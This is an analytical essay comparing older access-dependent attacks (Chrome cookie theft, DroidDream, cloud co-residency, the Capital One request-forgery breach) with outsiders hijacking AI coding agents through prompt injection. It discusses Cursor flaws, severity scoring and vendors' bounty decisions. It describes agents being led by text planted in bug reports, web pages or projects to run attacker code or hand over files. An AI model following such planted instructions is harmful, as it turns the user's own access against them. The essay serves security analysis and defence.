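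Google said that the change "increases the cost of data theft to attackers" and makes them easier to detect, but didn't promise that it would stop them. So the defence doesn't quite contradict the FAQ, in which Chromium's developers still maintain that nothing they do could provide a serious guarantee. But they had treated the lack of a guarantee as a reason to leave the problem alone, while Google decided that making theft harder was worth the trouble. In the table's terms, Google moved the cookies from the user's ordinary files into the protected store.

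This meant that researchers could now report ways of opening the store, whereas under the older reasoning a malicious program reading the user's cookies wasn't a security bug. Ari Novick of the security company CyberArk reported a flaw in App-Bound Encryption in December 2024, and Chrome's release notes, which FreeBSD reproduces, list it as a security bug of medium severity. According to Intruder, which tracks published flaws, it affected Chrome versions before 142 and scored 5.5 on CVSS. The attack is local and requires no prior privileges, but the victim has to do something with a malicious file.

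VulnCheck's *Google Chrome AppBound Encryption Downgrade and Authentication Bypass*, which also credits Novick, rates closely related work as critical, with a score of 9. VulnCheck used a newer version of CVSS and, unlike the 5.5 score, counted serious harm to other systems. The work also concerned encryption built into Windows, and the trade site Enterprise Security Tech reported that Microsoft decided it didn't meet the bar for a security fix. Google had a partial fix by late June 2025 but left it off by default.

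### How the defence has fared

App-Bound Encryption helped at first. Harris (2025), in *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security*, reported a "substantial reduction" in this type of account hijacking. He also saw more attackers using another route to the cookies, which Chrome's developers moved to close in version 136. Elastic Security Labs found that, within months, many infostealers had new code to get around the defence and stay competitive. Their makers were still finding new ways around it later. Kaspersky's *New VoidStealer Trojan bypasses Chrome's stored data protection* describes another infostealer that does so, and notes that it wasn't the first.

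The expected-profit formula helps explain why the benefit was hard to sustain. Writing code to defeat a defence is mostly a fixed cost, which the malware developer pays again only when Google changes something. The added risk of detection lasts longer because it applies to every victim.

By April 2026 Google had conceded part of the old argument. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, wrote that software alone can't reliably stop malware from copying cookies on any operating system. The system they describe makes stolen cookies less useful instead. The browser creates a secret key in a security chip, and the key can't leave the machine. Websites that support the system issue short-lived cookies and renew them only if the browser proves it has the key, so a cookie copied to another computer soon expires.

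Ackerman and colleagues reported a significant reduction in session theft where this protection was in use. Neither they nor Harris, who reported the earlier drop, gave a figure, so outsiders can't tell how large either effect was. Both reports also come from the company that built the defences. Still, the second approach looks more durable, because the secret it depends on stays in a security chip, while sophisticated malware can read the files and memory that hold the cookies.

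Tying a session to one machine does little to stop a thief who can use it on that machine without taking the cookie elsewhere. *AmnesiaStealer Hijacks Chromium Sessions to Give Attackers Live Browser Control on macOS* (The Hacker News, August 2026) described malware that lets attackers operate a browser on the victim's own Mac. An outsider who steers an AI agent would be in a similar position, since the agent uses the victim's accounts from wherever the victim has already signed in.

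## How mobile phones and cloud computing changed the calculation before

Before AI agents, smartphones and cloud computing also made people reconsider attacks that need prior access. Phones confined each program to its own data, so an attacker had more to gain by breaking out. In the cloud, attackers could get access cheaply by renting space on the same hardware as their victims.

### Phones put walls between programs

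Desktop programs normally have their user's permissions. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) points out that an attacker who gets a malicious program running on a desktop computer often doesn't need to break through a security boundary. Ransomware can encrypt the user's files because the user has permission to rewrite them. Raymond Chen had this arrangement in mind when he rejected vulnerability reports that assumed the attacker already had access to the computer.

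Android, Google's phone operating system, gives each app its own identity and private files, which other apps normally can't open. As a general rule, an action needs the consent of the user, the developers of the apps involved and the operating system. When a user sends a photo from one app to another, for example, the user picks the receiving app, the first app offers the photo, the second accepts it, and Android ensures that the second app gets only that photo. A malicious game therefore can't get a banking app's private data just by fooling the user.

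All four researchers worked at Google, so the paper describes Android as its builders intended it to work. The researchers acknowledge that some parts of the system still have more power than they should under the model.

These walls gave new value to flaws that let an app get past them. On a phone, a malicious photo-sorting program might need such a flaw to reach anything beyond its own files and what the user has let it see. In terms of the earlier example, phones moved most of the user's data into the protected store.

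Desktop users had installed strangers' software for decades, so it had never been very hard to get a program onto a victim's device. App stores then let attackers conveniently reach many phones at once. Android also lets users install apps from other sources, and its designers assume that some code on a phone will be hostile.

### DroidDream and what followed

In early March 2011, Google removed more than 50 infected apps from Android Market, its app store at the time. *Google Android Malware Threat Targets App Market* (Prince, 2011) reports that the apps had appeared under three developer names and contained malware called DroidDream. Silicon UK's *Google Issues Android Security Patch, After Attacks* put the number of downloads at 50,000 to 200,000. The malware could take control of a phone, send personal details to a remote server, and download more code.

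FutureFive's *Android Market attacked, killswitch used* reported that DroidDream used known flaws that no longer worked on Android 2.2.2 or later. The attackers didn't need to discover a new flaw, which fits Allodi, Massacci and Williams's model of the work-averse attacker. Hundreds of manufacturers make Android devices, and Mayrhofer and colleagues note that changes to the system's interfaces can take time to spread among them.

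Google believed the attackers had obtained only codes identifying the phones and details of the Android version, though they could have accessed other data. They may therefore have gained little. But malware that can download more code is useful to someone who hasn't yet decided what to do with the phones, so its makers may have planned to profit later.

Google responded within days. In *An Update on Android Market Security* (2011), the company said it was remotely deleting the apps from affected phones and sending those phones an update to undo the exploits. It had also suspended the developers' accounts and contacted law enforcement.

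The attackers returned by the end of May. eWeek reported that the security company Lookout had found a modified version of the malware, DroidDream Light, in 26 apps, and that it had probably affected 30,000 to 120,000 users. Someone had added the malicious code to copies of other developers' apps and published them under a different account. Lookout found them after a developer noticed an altered copy of his app.

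Google's more lasting response was to check apps automatically. The company's *Android and Security* (2012) describes a service that ran every app in a simulated phone on Google's own computers to look for hidden malicious behaviour. The service also examined new developer accounts to keep repeat offenders out. Google reported that potentially malicious downloads fell by 40% between the first and second halves of 2011, even though security companies were reporting more malicious apps. Both DroidDream outbreaks happened in the first half of the year, so the scanner may not explain the whole drop.

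Android's permission system took years to change. Android 6.0, released in 2015, began asking for sensitive permissions while an app was running, and Android 10 added permissions that could depend on context in 2019. Mayrhofer and colleagues explain that people stop paying attention to prompts they see too often, so Android's designers try to show fewer prompts and request less in each. For example, an app can let the user pick one contact instead of requesting the whole address book.

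### Renting space on the victim's machine

When a company ran its own servers in its own building, an attacker who needed to start from one of those servers usually had to break in first. Cloud computing companies rent out servers, typically as virtual machines, which behave like separate computers but may share hardware with other customers' virtual machines. In 2009, anyone with an email address and a credit card could rent a small virtual machine from Amazon for ten cents an hour.

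Sharing hardware made side channels more important. A side channel reveals information indirectly, for example through how long an operation takes. Programs on the same processor often share its cache, a small, fast memory, and the time one program takes to use the cache can reveal something about what another is doing. Researchers had already used such methods to extract encryption keys from other programs on the same computer. Companies with their own servers had less reason to worry, because an attacker first had to get onto the machine.

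In *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (2009), Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues investigated whether an attacker could pay Amazon for a virtual machine on the same hardware as the victim. They split the problem into placement, which is getting the virtual machine onto that hardware, and extraction, which is learning something once it is there.

They first studied how Amazon assigned virtual machines to hardware, and found enough regularity to guess which kind of machine to rent, and where, to end up near a given target. To tell whether they had succeeded, they used a test based on network measurements. They checked the test by having pairs of their own virtual machines pass messages through a shared disk. Of 62 such attempts, 60 worked, and the other two each failed because of a single wrong bit.

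They then tried two strategies. The first was to rent many virtual machines and see where they landed. Over 18 days they rented 1,785, and these shared physical computers with 141 of the 1,686 public web servers on the target list, or 8.4%. The first 510 had already reached about 90% of those 141, so renting more helped little.

The other strategy targeted a particular victim. Amazon tended to put virtual machines started around the same time on the same hardware, so the researchers started 20 of their own shortly after the victim's. They tested this against victims they had set up themselves, and at least one of the 20 landed on the victim's hardware in 12 of 30 trials (40%). In a separate experiment, the success rate stayed about the same even two days after the victims had started.

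Twenty small machines at ten cents an hour cost $2 for the first hour. At a 40% success rate, that comes to about $5 per successful placement, the same as the cheap entry price in the earlier example. This is only a rough average, because some victims were on hardware that was already full, so an attacker could not place a machine beside them at any price. The researchers also tried to reach demonstration servers run by two companies. Both attempts on the first company succeeded. They reached the second company's server once, but later attempts failed after several rounds.

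The researchers had much less success extracting information. On Amazon's cloud, they could tell when a neighbouring machine was busy and estimate how much traffic a web server was getting. On a laboratory machine set up to resemble Amazon's, but with less background activity, they also detected the timing of keystrokes, missing about 5% of them. Earlier research had suggested that this timing could help recover a typed password. The researchers did not extract any encryption keys, and explained that several features of Amazon's system made this harder than on an ordinary computer.

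The study therefore showed that access had become cheap, but a criminal would still have struggled to make money from it. The researchers thought that hiding the cloud's layout would only slow a determined attacker. Blocking the side channels would require finding all of them. They recommended letting customers pay for machines that no other customer could use, and calculated that this need leave no more than one physical machine's worth of capacity unused per customer for a given type of virtual machine.

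### A server that asks on a stranger's behalf

Another old weakness, server-side request forgery, became the basis for an actual crime. Many web servers fetch information from other computers, and in this attack an outsider gets a server to make a request that the outsider couldn't make directly. The server is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, and what the outsider can gain depends on what the server can reach.

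Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, put valuable credentials within attackers' reach. Programs running there often need credentials to open stored files or use other services. Developers could write them into the program or copy them onto each machine, but this was risky and inconvenient. AWS therefore provided an internal service that supplied temporary credentials on request, as its *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains. Only software on the machine could contact this service.

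The weakness was that software on the machine could make a request on behalf of someone outside it. Amazon's solution to one security problem had made an older one more serious, because a trick that had previously reached whatever was on a company's internal network could now return credentials.

In March 2019, an intruder used this method to steal data from Capital One, a large American bank. Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019) describes how a misconfigured firewall, which was supposed to filter out harmful requests, passed one to the credential service. The service returned credentials with the firewall's permissions, which were much broader than the firewall needed. These credentials allowed the intruder to list and read the bank's stored files.

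Capital One says the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. Most had applied for credit cards. The stolen data included about 140,000 US Social Security numbers and a million Canadian Social Insurance Numbers. The theft took place on 22 and 23 March, but an outside researcher alerted the bank only on 17 July.

### What the intruder spent and gained

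The intruder was Paige Thompson, an engineer who had left Amazon more than two years before she began the attacks. According to the Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025), she used a program to scan millions of internet addresses for vulnerable systems, obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations, and stole data from at least 30.

Even if "millions" means only two million, 200 organisations is one for every 10,000 addresses scanned. At that rate, an attacker who paid $50 per attempt would have spent $500,000 for each organisation, but an automated scan costs almost nothing per address. The scheme probably took more labour than money. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions* reports that she spent hundreds of hours on it.

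Her gains are harder to establish. She looked into ways of profiting from the stolen data but didn't sell it, though she did mine cryptocurrency on her victims' cloud accounts at their expense. Prosecutors said she withdrew about $40,000 from one of her cryptocurrency wallets while on release. The Ninth Circuit doesn't say how much of that came from mining, and she may have earned more. The court put the damage she caused at $40 million or more, a thousand times the withdrawal, so victims' losses are a poor guide to G, the attacker's gain from a success.

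Her case also illustrates the risk of punishment, which the expected-profit formula leaves out. The trial judge sentenced her to the roughly 100 days she had already served, plus five years of probation. He agreed with prosecutors that other people weighing the risks and benefits might then decide to take the chance. In March 2025 the appeals court threw out the sentence as unreasonably low, partly because the judge had given too little weight to deterring others.

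The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, fined the bank $80 million for failing to set up effective risk assessment before moving important operations to the cloud (OCC, 2020). The bank also settled customers' lawsuits for $190 million.

### Amazon's repair and its slow adoption

People had known about the problem for years. US senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon. According to CIO Dive, they said one researcher had demonstrated the problem publicly in 2014 and another had warned Amazon about it in August 2018. *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, from Wyden's office, quotes their claim that Amazon's competitors had addressed the threat several years earlier. A Cloudflare security manager likewise told Krebs on Security that Google's cloud already required extra identifying information in such requests.

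Amazon blamed the misconfigured firewall. In The Hill's *Democrats call on FTC to investigate security of Amazon servers*, an Amazon spokesperson said request forgery was only one of many steps in the attack and "could have been substituted for a number of other methods", given the access the intruder already had.

Amazon's argument is Chen's airtight hatchway again, and it would be convincing if the intruder had already controlled the firewall. According to Krebs on Security, she could only make the firewall forward requests, and the credentials gave her the rest of her access. Amazon had a stronger case that the bank shared the blame, since the credentials would have been much less useful if the firewall had held only the permissions it needed.

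Amazon released a new version of the credential service on 19 November 2019, according to AWS's *Announcing Updates to Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service* (2019). That was four months after Capital One confirmed the breach. Amazon still described the old version as "fully secure". In the new version, software must first open a session with a kind of request that misconfigured firewalls rarely pass on. The software then receives a secret token, which it must include in every later request. By default, the reply containing the token can't travel beyond the machine. AWS said its analysis of real flaws found that this would stop the vast majority of forged requests.

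However, Amazon left the old version on by default, so customers were protected only if they turned it off, and most were slow to do so. Datadog Security Labs' *Misconfiguration Spotlight* estimated that as many as 93% of Amazon's virtual machines did not enforce the new version in September 2022. The same lab's *From detection to enforcement* put enforcement at 21% in 2023 and 32% in 2024, and *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) put it at half. Datadog sells security monitoring and its figures come from its own customers, so other companies may have done better or worse.

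Defaults seem to have mattered a great deal. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* notes that Microsoft's and Google's clouds enforce similar protection by default, while Amazon's customers historically had to enforce it on each machine. Amazon announced in November 2023 that new types of virtual machine would support only the new version, though InfoQ (2023) reported that customers could still enable the old one. Amazon released the repair five years after the public demonstration, and its customers took another six years to enforce it on half of the machines.

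### How far the comparison holds for agents

Mobile phones, cloud computing and delegation to AI agents each changed who has access at the start of an attack. They differ in what an outsider starts with and what still protects the victim.

| Case | What the outsider starts with | What still protects the victim's data |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious phone app | A program on the victim's phone | Walls between apps, enforced by the operating system |
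| Rented virtual machine | A program on the victim's hardware | Separation between virtual machines |
| Forged server request | A request sent by the victim's server | The credential service's rules and the server's permissions |
| Hijacked agent | Text that the victim's agent reads | The model's judgement, plus any sandbox or approval step |

The forged request used against Capital One is the closest match to hijacking an AI agent. Capital One's firewall, like a hijacked agent, was a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own permissions for an attacker, and its broad permissions made the consequences worse. In both cases an attacker can try many targets with little effort, although an agent's response to a piece of text is less predictable than a misconfigured firewall's response to a request.

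Phones are a poorer match because they divided authority among programs, whereas an agent combines it in one program. An attacker who misleads a coding agent that has a developer's full access may not need an escape like DroidDream's from one app into the rest of the phone. Such agents bring back the desktop arrangement, in which a program runs with all of its user's access, except that the attacker now needs to supply only text. If the agent runs in a sandbox, the comparison with phones works better, because flaws that let it escape become valuable again.

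Android offers one precedent for giving a single program authority over many others. Its accessibility services help people with disabilities by letting one app read and operate what other apps show on the screen, which bypasses the usual isolation between apps. The user has to consent, but Mayrhofer and colleagues report that attackers abused this access anyway, and Android's developers restricted it. This suggests that a user's consent is weak protection when a useful program needs access to nearly everything.

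A bigger difference is that phones and clouds have enforced boundaries. Google could fix the flaws that DroidDream used, so those exploits stopped working on updated phones. Amazon could make its credential service refuse any request without a token, instead of relying on firewalls to detect malicious requests. Language models have no comparable boundary between instructions and the material they work on, though designers can enforce limits outside the model, as Amazon did outside the firewall.

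Side channels are a partial exception, because they leak information across a boundary that otherwise works. Ristenpart and colleagues concluded that the only complete protection available in 2009 was to keep strangers off the same hardware. The equivalent for an agent with valuable access would be to keep it from reading strangers' text. A company can pay for its own server, but a developer who wants an agent to fix reported bugs has to let it read the reports, which strangers may have written.

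Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) argues that AI is changing the speed and scale of cloud security "but not its fundamentals". It describes autonomous agents that chain together ordinary weaknesses, including exposed credential services and overly broad permissions. This supports the view that old weaknesses can regain value. But these agents work for the attacker, and the data come from cloud systems, so the report is weaker evidence about agents that victims themselves have authorised.

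The earlier cases also suggest that early incident counts may be too low. Banking Dive reported that when Senator Wyden asked about the Capital One breach, Amazon's security chief replied that the company knew of no other "noteworthy" compromises of its customers. He allowed that customers might not have told Amazon about a small number of cases. But Thompson, the Capital One attacker, had taken credentials from at least 200 organisations.

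## How an agent supplies the access an attacker used to need

Suppose the stranger who reported the crash on an empty file is a criminal. They have an account on a public website and can type into a form there, but they can't log in to the developer's laptop or run anything on it. The developer's coding agent is already on the other side of what Raymond Chen calls the airtight hatchway. It can use the developer's files, command line and signed-in accounts, and it is about to read what the stranger typed.

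An outsider can use an attack technique that requires prior privileges when an agent already has those privileges. The outsider supplies text or a software package that the agent will open, and the technique turns an action the agent is willing to take into one that serves the outsider.

Such techniques often gave the attacker Chen had in mind almost nothing beyond what they already had, because that attacker was already on the laptop. The stranger starts with no access, so almost anything the technique achieves on the laptop is a gain.

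### When an old technique is worth using

When people delegate to an agent, old attack techniques are most useful if the agent or the limits around it stop an openly harmful request but allow a step that looks like ordinary work. If the agent refuses everything a stranger asks, even a clever technique gets the stranger nothing, and if it obeys every request, the stranger doesn't need a technique and can simply ask for the files.

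To use invented numbers, suppose an agent hands over $100 worth of files once in every 10,000 times a stranger asks outright. If each attempt costs one cent, the attacker only breaks even. Now suppose the agent will take an innocent-looking step once in 500 attempts, and an old technique turns that step into access to the same files half the time. The attack then works once in 1,000 attempts and brings in an average of ten cents per attempt, of which nine are profit before fixed costs.

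The attack may also take little upfront work. Researchers may have published the technique years ago, and the company responsible may have left the flaw unfixed because exploiting it required prior access.

### Presence on the machine

Many old techniques required the attacker to run a program on the victim's computer or use the computer in person. A coding agent is already running there, so an outsider only has to influence it.

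A flaw in Cursor (CVE-2026-22708), a code editor with a built-in agent, allowed text that the agent read to trigger a technique researchers had published in 2020. The technique was of little practical use then because it needed direct access to the machine. *The Agent Security Paradox*, by the flaw's finder, argues that agents removed that barrier and the need for somebody to carry out the steps by hand. Cursor received a report of the flaw in August 2025, called the problem a "systemic issue" the following month, and released a fix in January 2026.

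The attacker still had to get text in front of the agent, and the model had to follow it. The user's settings also mattered, since the flaw affected people who had set the agent to run commands automatically from an approved list, according to *CVE-2026-22708* in the US National Vulnerability Database. People use such a list to be careful without having to approve everything.

MITRE, a non-profit organisation, runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its entry *Local AI Agent* covers agents that operate a person's computer or browser. MITRE warns that anyone who takes control of such an agent effectively gains "the same level of access as the agent", and that this can mean complete control of the machine.

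That is the most an attacker could get, and many would get less. An attacker who influences one paragraph of what an agent reads doesn't control the agent, which may carry out one request and refuse the next, whereas the attacker's own program would run the same instructions every time. A sandbox may also keep the agent away from most of the machine. Access through somebody else's agent is therefore less dependable than a conventional break-in, and it ends with the agent's job unless the attacker manages to leave something behind. It is attractive because it takes less effort to get.

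### The user's authority

Being on a machine is different from being able to act as its user. A thief with a stolen password can use the victim's account from another country, while someone with a guest account on the victim's computer may be able to do very little. To act as the user, an attacker normally had to steal a credential, trick the user, or run a program under the user's account.

An agent already has the access an attacker used to need. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "unconstrained delegation" for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such an agent can use everything the user is signed in to without logging in again, and nobody can tell from the services' logs whether the agent or the user acted.

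Some agents run remotely but still act with the user's authority. NVD's *CVE-2026-61613* describes a flaw in Cursor's cloud agents, which work in a remote session. Before Cursor fixed it on 31 March 2026, attacker-controlled web content could lead to the attacker's code running inside that session, with access to the files, credentials and access tokens available there. Keeping the user's laptop updated and well protected would not have prevented this, because the attacker didn't need access to the laptop.

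The attacker still needs the agent's accounts to permit the action. An agent with a token that can only read one project can't publish a new version of the program, even if an attacker controls it. Services can also require something the agent doesn't have. If a bank requires a code from the customer's phone before each transfer, an agent that can't read the phone can't make the transfer.

Narrower permissions are an obvious response. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked permission frameworks for AI agents third in importance among the field's priorities. The paper discloses as a conflict of interest that one of its authors co-founded a company that makes tools for overseeing agents.

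### Steps that somebody had to perform in order

The bug in Chen's 2006 example took seven steps to exploit. Someone had to carry them out, notice when one went wrong, and correct it. An attacker could do this only after gaining access. Talking a victim through the strange steps over the phone would give the victim seven chances to make a mistake or become suspicious.

An attacker who hijacks a coding agent doesn't have to write a program that anticipates every error message, because the agent can read the message and try something else, as it does in its normal work.

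However, the attack succeeds only if the agent carries out every step. If each of seven steps works 90% of the time, all seven work about 48% of the time. That falls to less than 1% if each step works only half the time. This calculation allows no second attempts, so it underestimates the success rate of an agent that recovers from errors. It is more accurate for refusals, since an agent that has recognised an attack may abandon the whole sequence.

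Splitting an attack into steps can also make it harder to recognise. Shahriar and colleagues describe research in which a series of actions ended with an attacker's code running inside a restricted environment. They note that a filter checking one action at a time would have had no reason to stop any of them. A person approving actions one by one would have much the same difficulty.

Some evidence suggests that earlier agents were bad at carrying out attacks, even when attackers could divert them. In WASP, a test of web agents that the survey covers, injected text diverted agents from their task in up to 86% of cases, but the agents completed the attacker's goal in only about 17%. WASP, which used models from early 2025, calls this "security by incompetence". It probably won't last, because companies are working hard to make agents better at finishing long tasks, and attackers who divert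 those agents will benefit from the improvement too.

### Knowledge of the victim's setup

Attackers used to have to know or guess how a victim's computer was set up. A method written for one program, version or folder might fail on the next machine. In Herley's model, this variety protected people by splitting them into small pools, each of which needed a different attack.

An agent has to learn how its user's project is organised to work on it. A stranger who can influence the agent may therefore be able to describe a goal and let the agent work out the details, which could differ on every machine. The same text might then work on several of Herley's small pools.

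Shahriar and colleagues found that many published attacks transfer between models and agent designs with little modification. Text that misleads one model may therefore mislead another, so using different models may not bring back much of the variety. This is fairly weak evidence about a typical attempt, because some attacks may not transfer and researchers are more likely to publish those that do.

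Knowing the target's setup still helps. CVE-2026-22708 worked only on versions of Cursor before 2.3 with particular settings, and a stranger filing a bug report can't see which editor the developer uses. But an attacker who pays one cent per attempt can try every developer without finding out who is vulnerable.

### How much access researchers assume

Most research on attacking agents assumes an attacker who starts with very little access, as we would expect if agents supply what is missing. Shahriar and colleagues found 77 papers on threats to agents that stated what access the attacker had to the model. In 51.9% of them, the attacker could only send queries and see the answers. In another 27.3%, the attacker had no access to the model. In the remaining 20.8%, the attacker had some inside knowledge, such as the model's standing instructions or its internal parameters.

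These figures count access to a model, which is different from access to a victim's computer. An attacker who can query a popular model may just have bought a subscription. The survey's figures on other requirements are more relevant. Among all 86 threat papers, 5.8% required the ability to run the agent's tools and 2.3% required the ability to write to its memory.

More than half of the attacks in the survey, 56.8%, came through the conversation itself. The person typing there is often the user, trying to get a model to break its own rules, and a stranger with a bug report can't type into the developer's conversation. The survey also counted papers on attacks through channels much closer to hijacking: 24 on the responses of tools, 20 on web pages and other surroundings that the agent observes, and 17 on documents it retrieves, with some papers in more than one group.

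Shahriar and colleagues warn that the pattern partly reflects convenience, since attacks that need no special access are the easiest to study. The papers therefore can't show what share of real attacks would need prior privileges, but researchers have repeatedly made agents misbehave without them.

Of the 79 papers that stated an attacker's goal, 65.8% described attacks meant to make the agent take an unauthorised action, while only 12.7% described attacks meant to gain higher privileges or take over the system. A possible reason is that attackers have less need for higher privileges when the agent's are already enough, whereas intruders in company networks often have to gain them.

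### Scoring CVE-2026-22708

In its advisory for CVE-2026-22708, GitHub scored the flaw under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), setting Attack Vector to Network and both Privileges Required and User Interaction to None. The 2020 technique had required access to the machine, but GitHub scored this flaw from the position of an outside attacker who didn't need that access.

GitHub gave the flaw an overall score of 7.2 out of 10, but Tenable's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026) lists 9.2. Intruder shows both GitHub's score and a 9.8 from NIST, which runs the National Vulnerability Database.

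| Score | Source of the score | CVSS version | How hard to exploit | Allowance for lack of known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 (high) | GitHub | 4.0 | Hard, with special conditions | Yes |
| 9.2 (critical) | GitHub's inputs, as listed by Tenable | 4.0 | Hard, with special conditions | No |
| 9.8 (critical) | NIST | 3.1 | Easy | No |

All three scores are based on the attacker needing no privileges. GitHub's score is 7.2 rather than 9.2 only because nobody had reported an exploit, which could change on any day. NIST's 9.8 is based on an older version of the scoring system and a different judgement of how difficult the attack is. Neither organisation explains its judgement in the public entry, but they may disagree because the attack is simple if the model follows the attacker's instructions, and it is hard to predict whether it will.

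CVSS isn't designed to express that uncertainty. It rates attack complexity as either low or high, so an agent that obeys a stranger half the time and one that obeys once in 10,000 attempts could both be rated "high". That difference determines whether an attack costing $50 per target is worth trying.

Scorers also have trouble deciding whose privileges to count. GitHub scored a related Cursor flaw 8.0, with Privileges Required set to High, according to vuln.today's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026). The advisory describes the attacker as "a malicious agent (ie prompt injection)", and an agent has privileges, though the stranger who wrote the injected text may have none. NIST scored the same flaw 9.9, according to VulDB.

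An older advisory suggests how quickly expectations changed. In April 2025, Cursor's developers disclosed that the agent could be made to edit files outside the open project. Tenable's *CVE-2025-32018* (2025) records that they called successful exploitation "highly impractical in real-world scenarios", and the score was based on an attacker who had some privileges and needed the user's help. Only nine months separate it from the advisory in which the attacker needs neither, though the two flaws differ in that the earlier one required deliberate prompting and showed the edit to the user.

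### The chance that anyone exploits it

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also manages, estimates how likely an attack is, while a severity score describes how bad it could be. For a flaw with an EPSS score of 90%, there is a 90% chance that somebody will exploit it in the next 30 days (GitHub, 2024).

The estimate for CVE-2026-22708 is tiny. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026), which tracks the scores, gives 0.05% in January 2026 and 0.04%, or about one in 2,500, on 12 June. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-22708* gives 0.07%, which is still lower than the scores of roughly four-fifths of all scored flaws.

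The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was similarly calm. In MITRE's official record of the flaw, it rated the potential technical impact of an attack as "total", but reported no known exploitation and judged that attackers couldn't readily automate the attack. That last judgement counts against the idea that hijacking agents is always a scalable attack. But CISA entered its assessment 16 minutes after the record was published, so it is little evidence of what attackers did later.

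These low numbers are plausible because they fit the evidence that most attackers ignore most flaws, and Cursor had also released a fix by the time the record appeared. But EPSS learns from recorded exploitation, and a hijacked agent's actions appear under the user's own name, so there may be little for anyone to record.

The estimates for this kind of flaw also depend heavily on the model behind them. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced a new version of the model for 15 June 2026. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) shows that the estimate for that related flaw rose from 0.04% to 0.48% the same day. The twelvefold jump probably reflects the new model more than any news about attackers. Both figures are low, but the second decimal place is unreliable.

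### Companies disagree about what counts as a flaw

CVE-2026-22708 received a CVE identifier and a fix, but companies have treated other reports very differently. Some have argued that the user accepted the risk by choosing to trust a project.

The disagreement is unusually easy to see in one case, where several companies received much the same report. In June 2026 the security company Cymulate described how several AI coding tools on Windows could run a malicious program included in somebody else's project. The developer only had to open the project or start the tool inside it. The attack works without prompt injection or a bad decision by a model. But the companies had to decide who is responsible for what a stranger's project contains, and the same question arises when an agent reads a stranger's text. The Hacker News (2026) compared their answers.

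| Company | Tool | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Codex desktop app | Closed the report as "Not Applicable" |
| Cursor | Cursor's command-line tool | Closed the report as "Informative" |
| GitHub | Copilot's command-line tool | Paid a bounty, then lowered the severity to low |
| Google | Gemini's command-line tool | Accepted the report as valid |

None of the four had released a fix by early June. Amazon Web Services (AWS) did fix a different flaw that Cymulate found in Kiro, an AWS coding tool, and gave it a CVE number. That flaw involved an agent writing to a file it should not have changed.

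As The Hacker News points out, the attacker in the reported scenario had published a project and waited for someone to download it. OpenAI reasoned that an attacker who could replace a program on the victim's computer must already have access to the system. This is the airtight hatchway argument, which is a good one when the attacker is already on the computer, but that wasn't the case here.

Cursor made a more careful case after another security company, Mindgard, published details in July of the same kind of flaw in Cursor's editor. Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026) sets out a "shared responsibility model" in which customers decide which projects, prompts, outside content and tools to bring in, and Cursor gives them controls for managing the risk. Its bug bounty generally excludes problems that depend on malicious material already being present.

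Companies have reasons besides avoiding a payment for not counting these attacks as vulnerabilities. A coding agent often has to run a project's tests, which are programs somebody wrote. A developer who asks the agent to run them is asking it to run that person's code, and no toolmaker can guarantee that the code is harmless. Prompt injection makes the problem worse. If nobody can train a model to resist every injection, a company that counted each successful one as a vulnerability would never run out of vulnerabilities to fix. Chen took a similar view of users who had clicked through a warning.

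Mindgard replies that Cursor's users never saw a warning. In *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*, it argues that responsibility can be shared only when software shows people the decisions they are supposed to make. Developers open unfamiliar projects every day to inspect them, and they expect that looking at code won't run it. Cursor recommended Workspace Trust, which opens unfamiliar projects in a restricted mode, but Mindgard notes that the feature was off by default and that the restricted mode disables the AI functions people use Cursor for. Mindgard also lists several older developer tools whose makers treated the same weakness as a vulnerability and fixed it.

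Mindgard sells AI security and found the flaw, so it has reasons to want people to take the report seriously. It still has the better argument on this flaw, because users can't accept a risk the software doesn't warn them about, and a setting few people know about isn't a warning.

Cursor seems to have partly changed its position. In August 2026 it added a note to its post saying that a program planted in this way no longer runs when someone opens the folder. It didn't revise its view of its bounty rules in the note. The change came about eight months after Mindgard reported the flaw in December 2025, and within weeks of Mindgard publishing the details.

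### Broken promises count, delegated access usually doesn't

Cursor does treat some flaws that begin with prompt injection as vulnerabilities, including CVE-2026-22708. Another advisory, which Intruder reproduces with a score of 8.7, concerned websites containing instructions that the agent might follow. Any agent that reads the web faces that risk, but Cursor treated this case as a vulnerability because an attacker who also had a way around the list of permitted commands could run commands the user did not intend.

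Google's bounty programme for AI products makes a similar distinction. It excludes prompt injection as such, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, but it pays for some of the consequences. Feedbagel's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty Program with Rewards Up to $30,000* gives examples such as an injection that makes a home assistant unlock a door and one that sends an attacker a summary of someone's email.

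In November 2025, the programmer Simon Willison noted that Google listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection as "known issues" in its coding tool, Antigravity. Google was working on them but wouldn't pay for new reports. In January 2026, the company Pillar Security reported a flaw that bypassed Antigravity's Secure Mode, a setting meant for cautious users. The attacker needed no elevated access, only a malicious document for the agent to read. Google did pay a bounty for this report and patched the flaw by the end of February, according to CyberScoop.

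These decisions are not perfectly consistent, but they suggest that companies tend to accept a report when an attacker gets past a control the company advertised. They are more likely to reject it, or at least not to pay, when an agent misuses access the user gave it. Microsoft's list of security boundaries makes much the same distinction.

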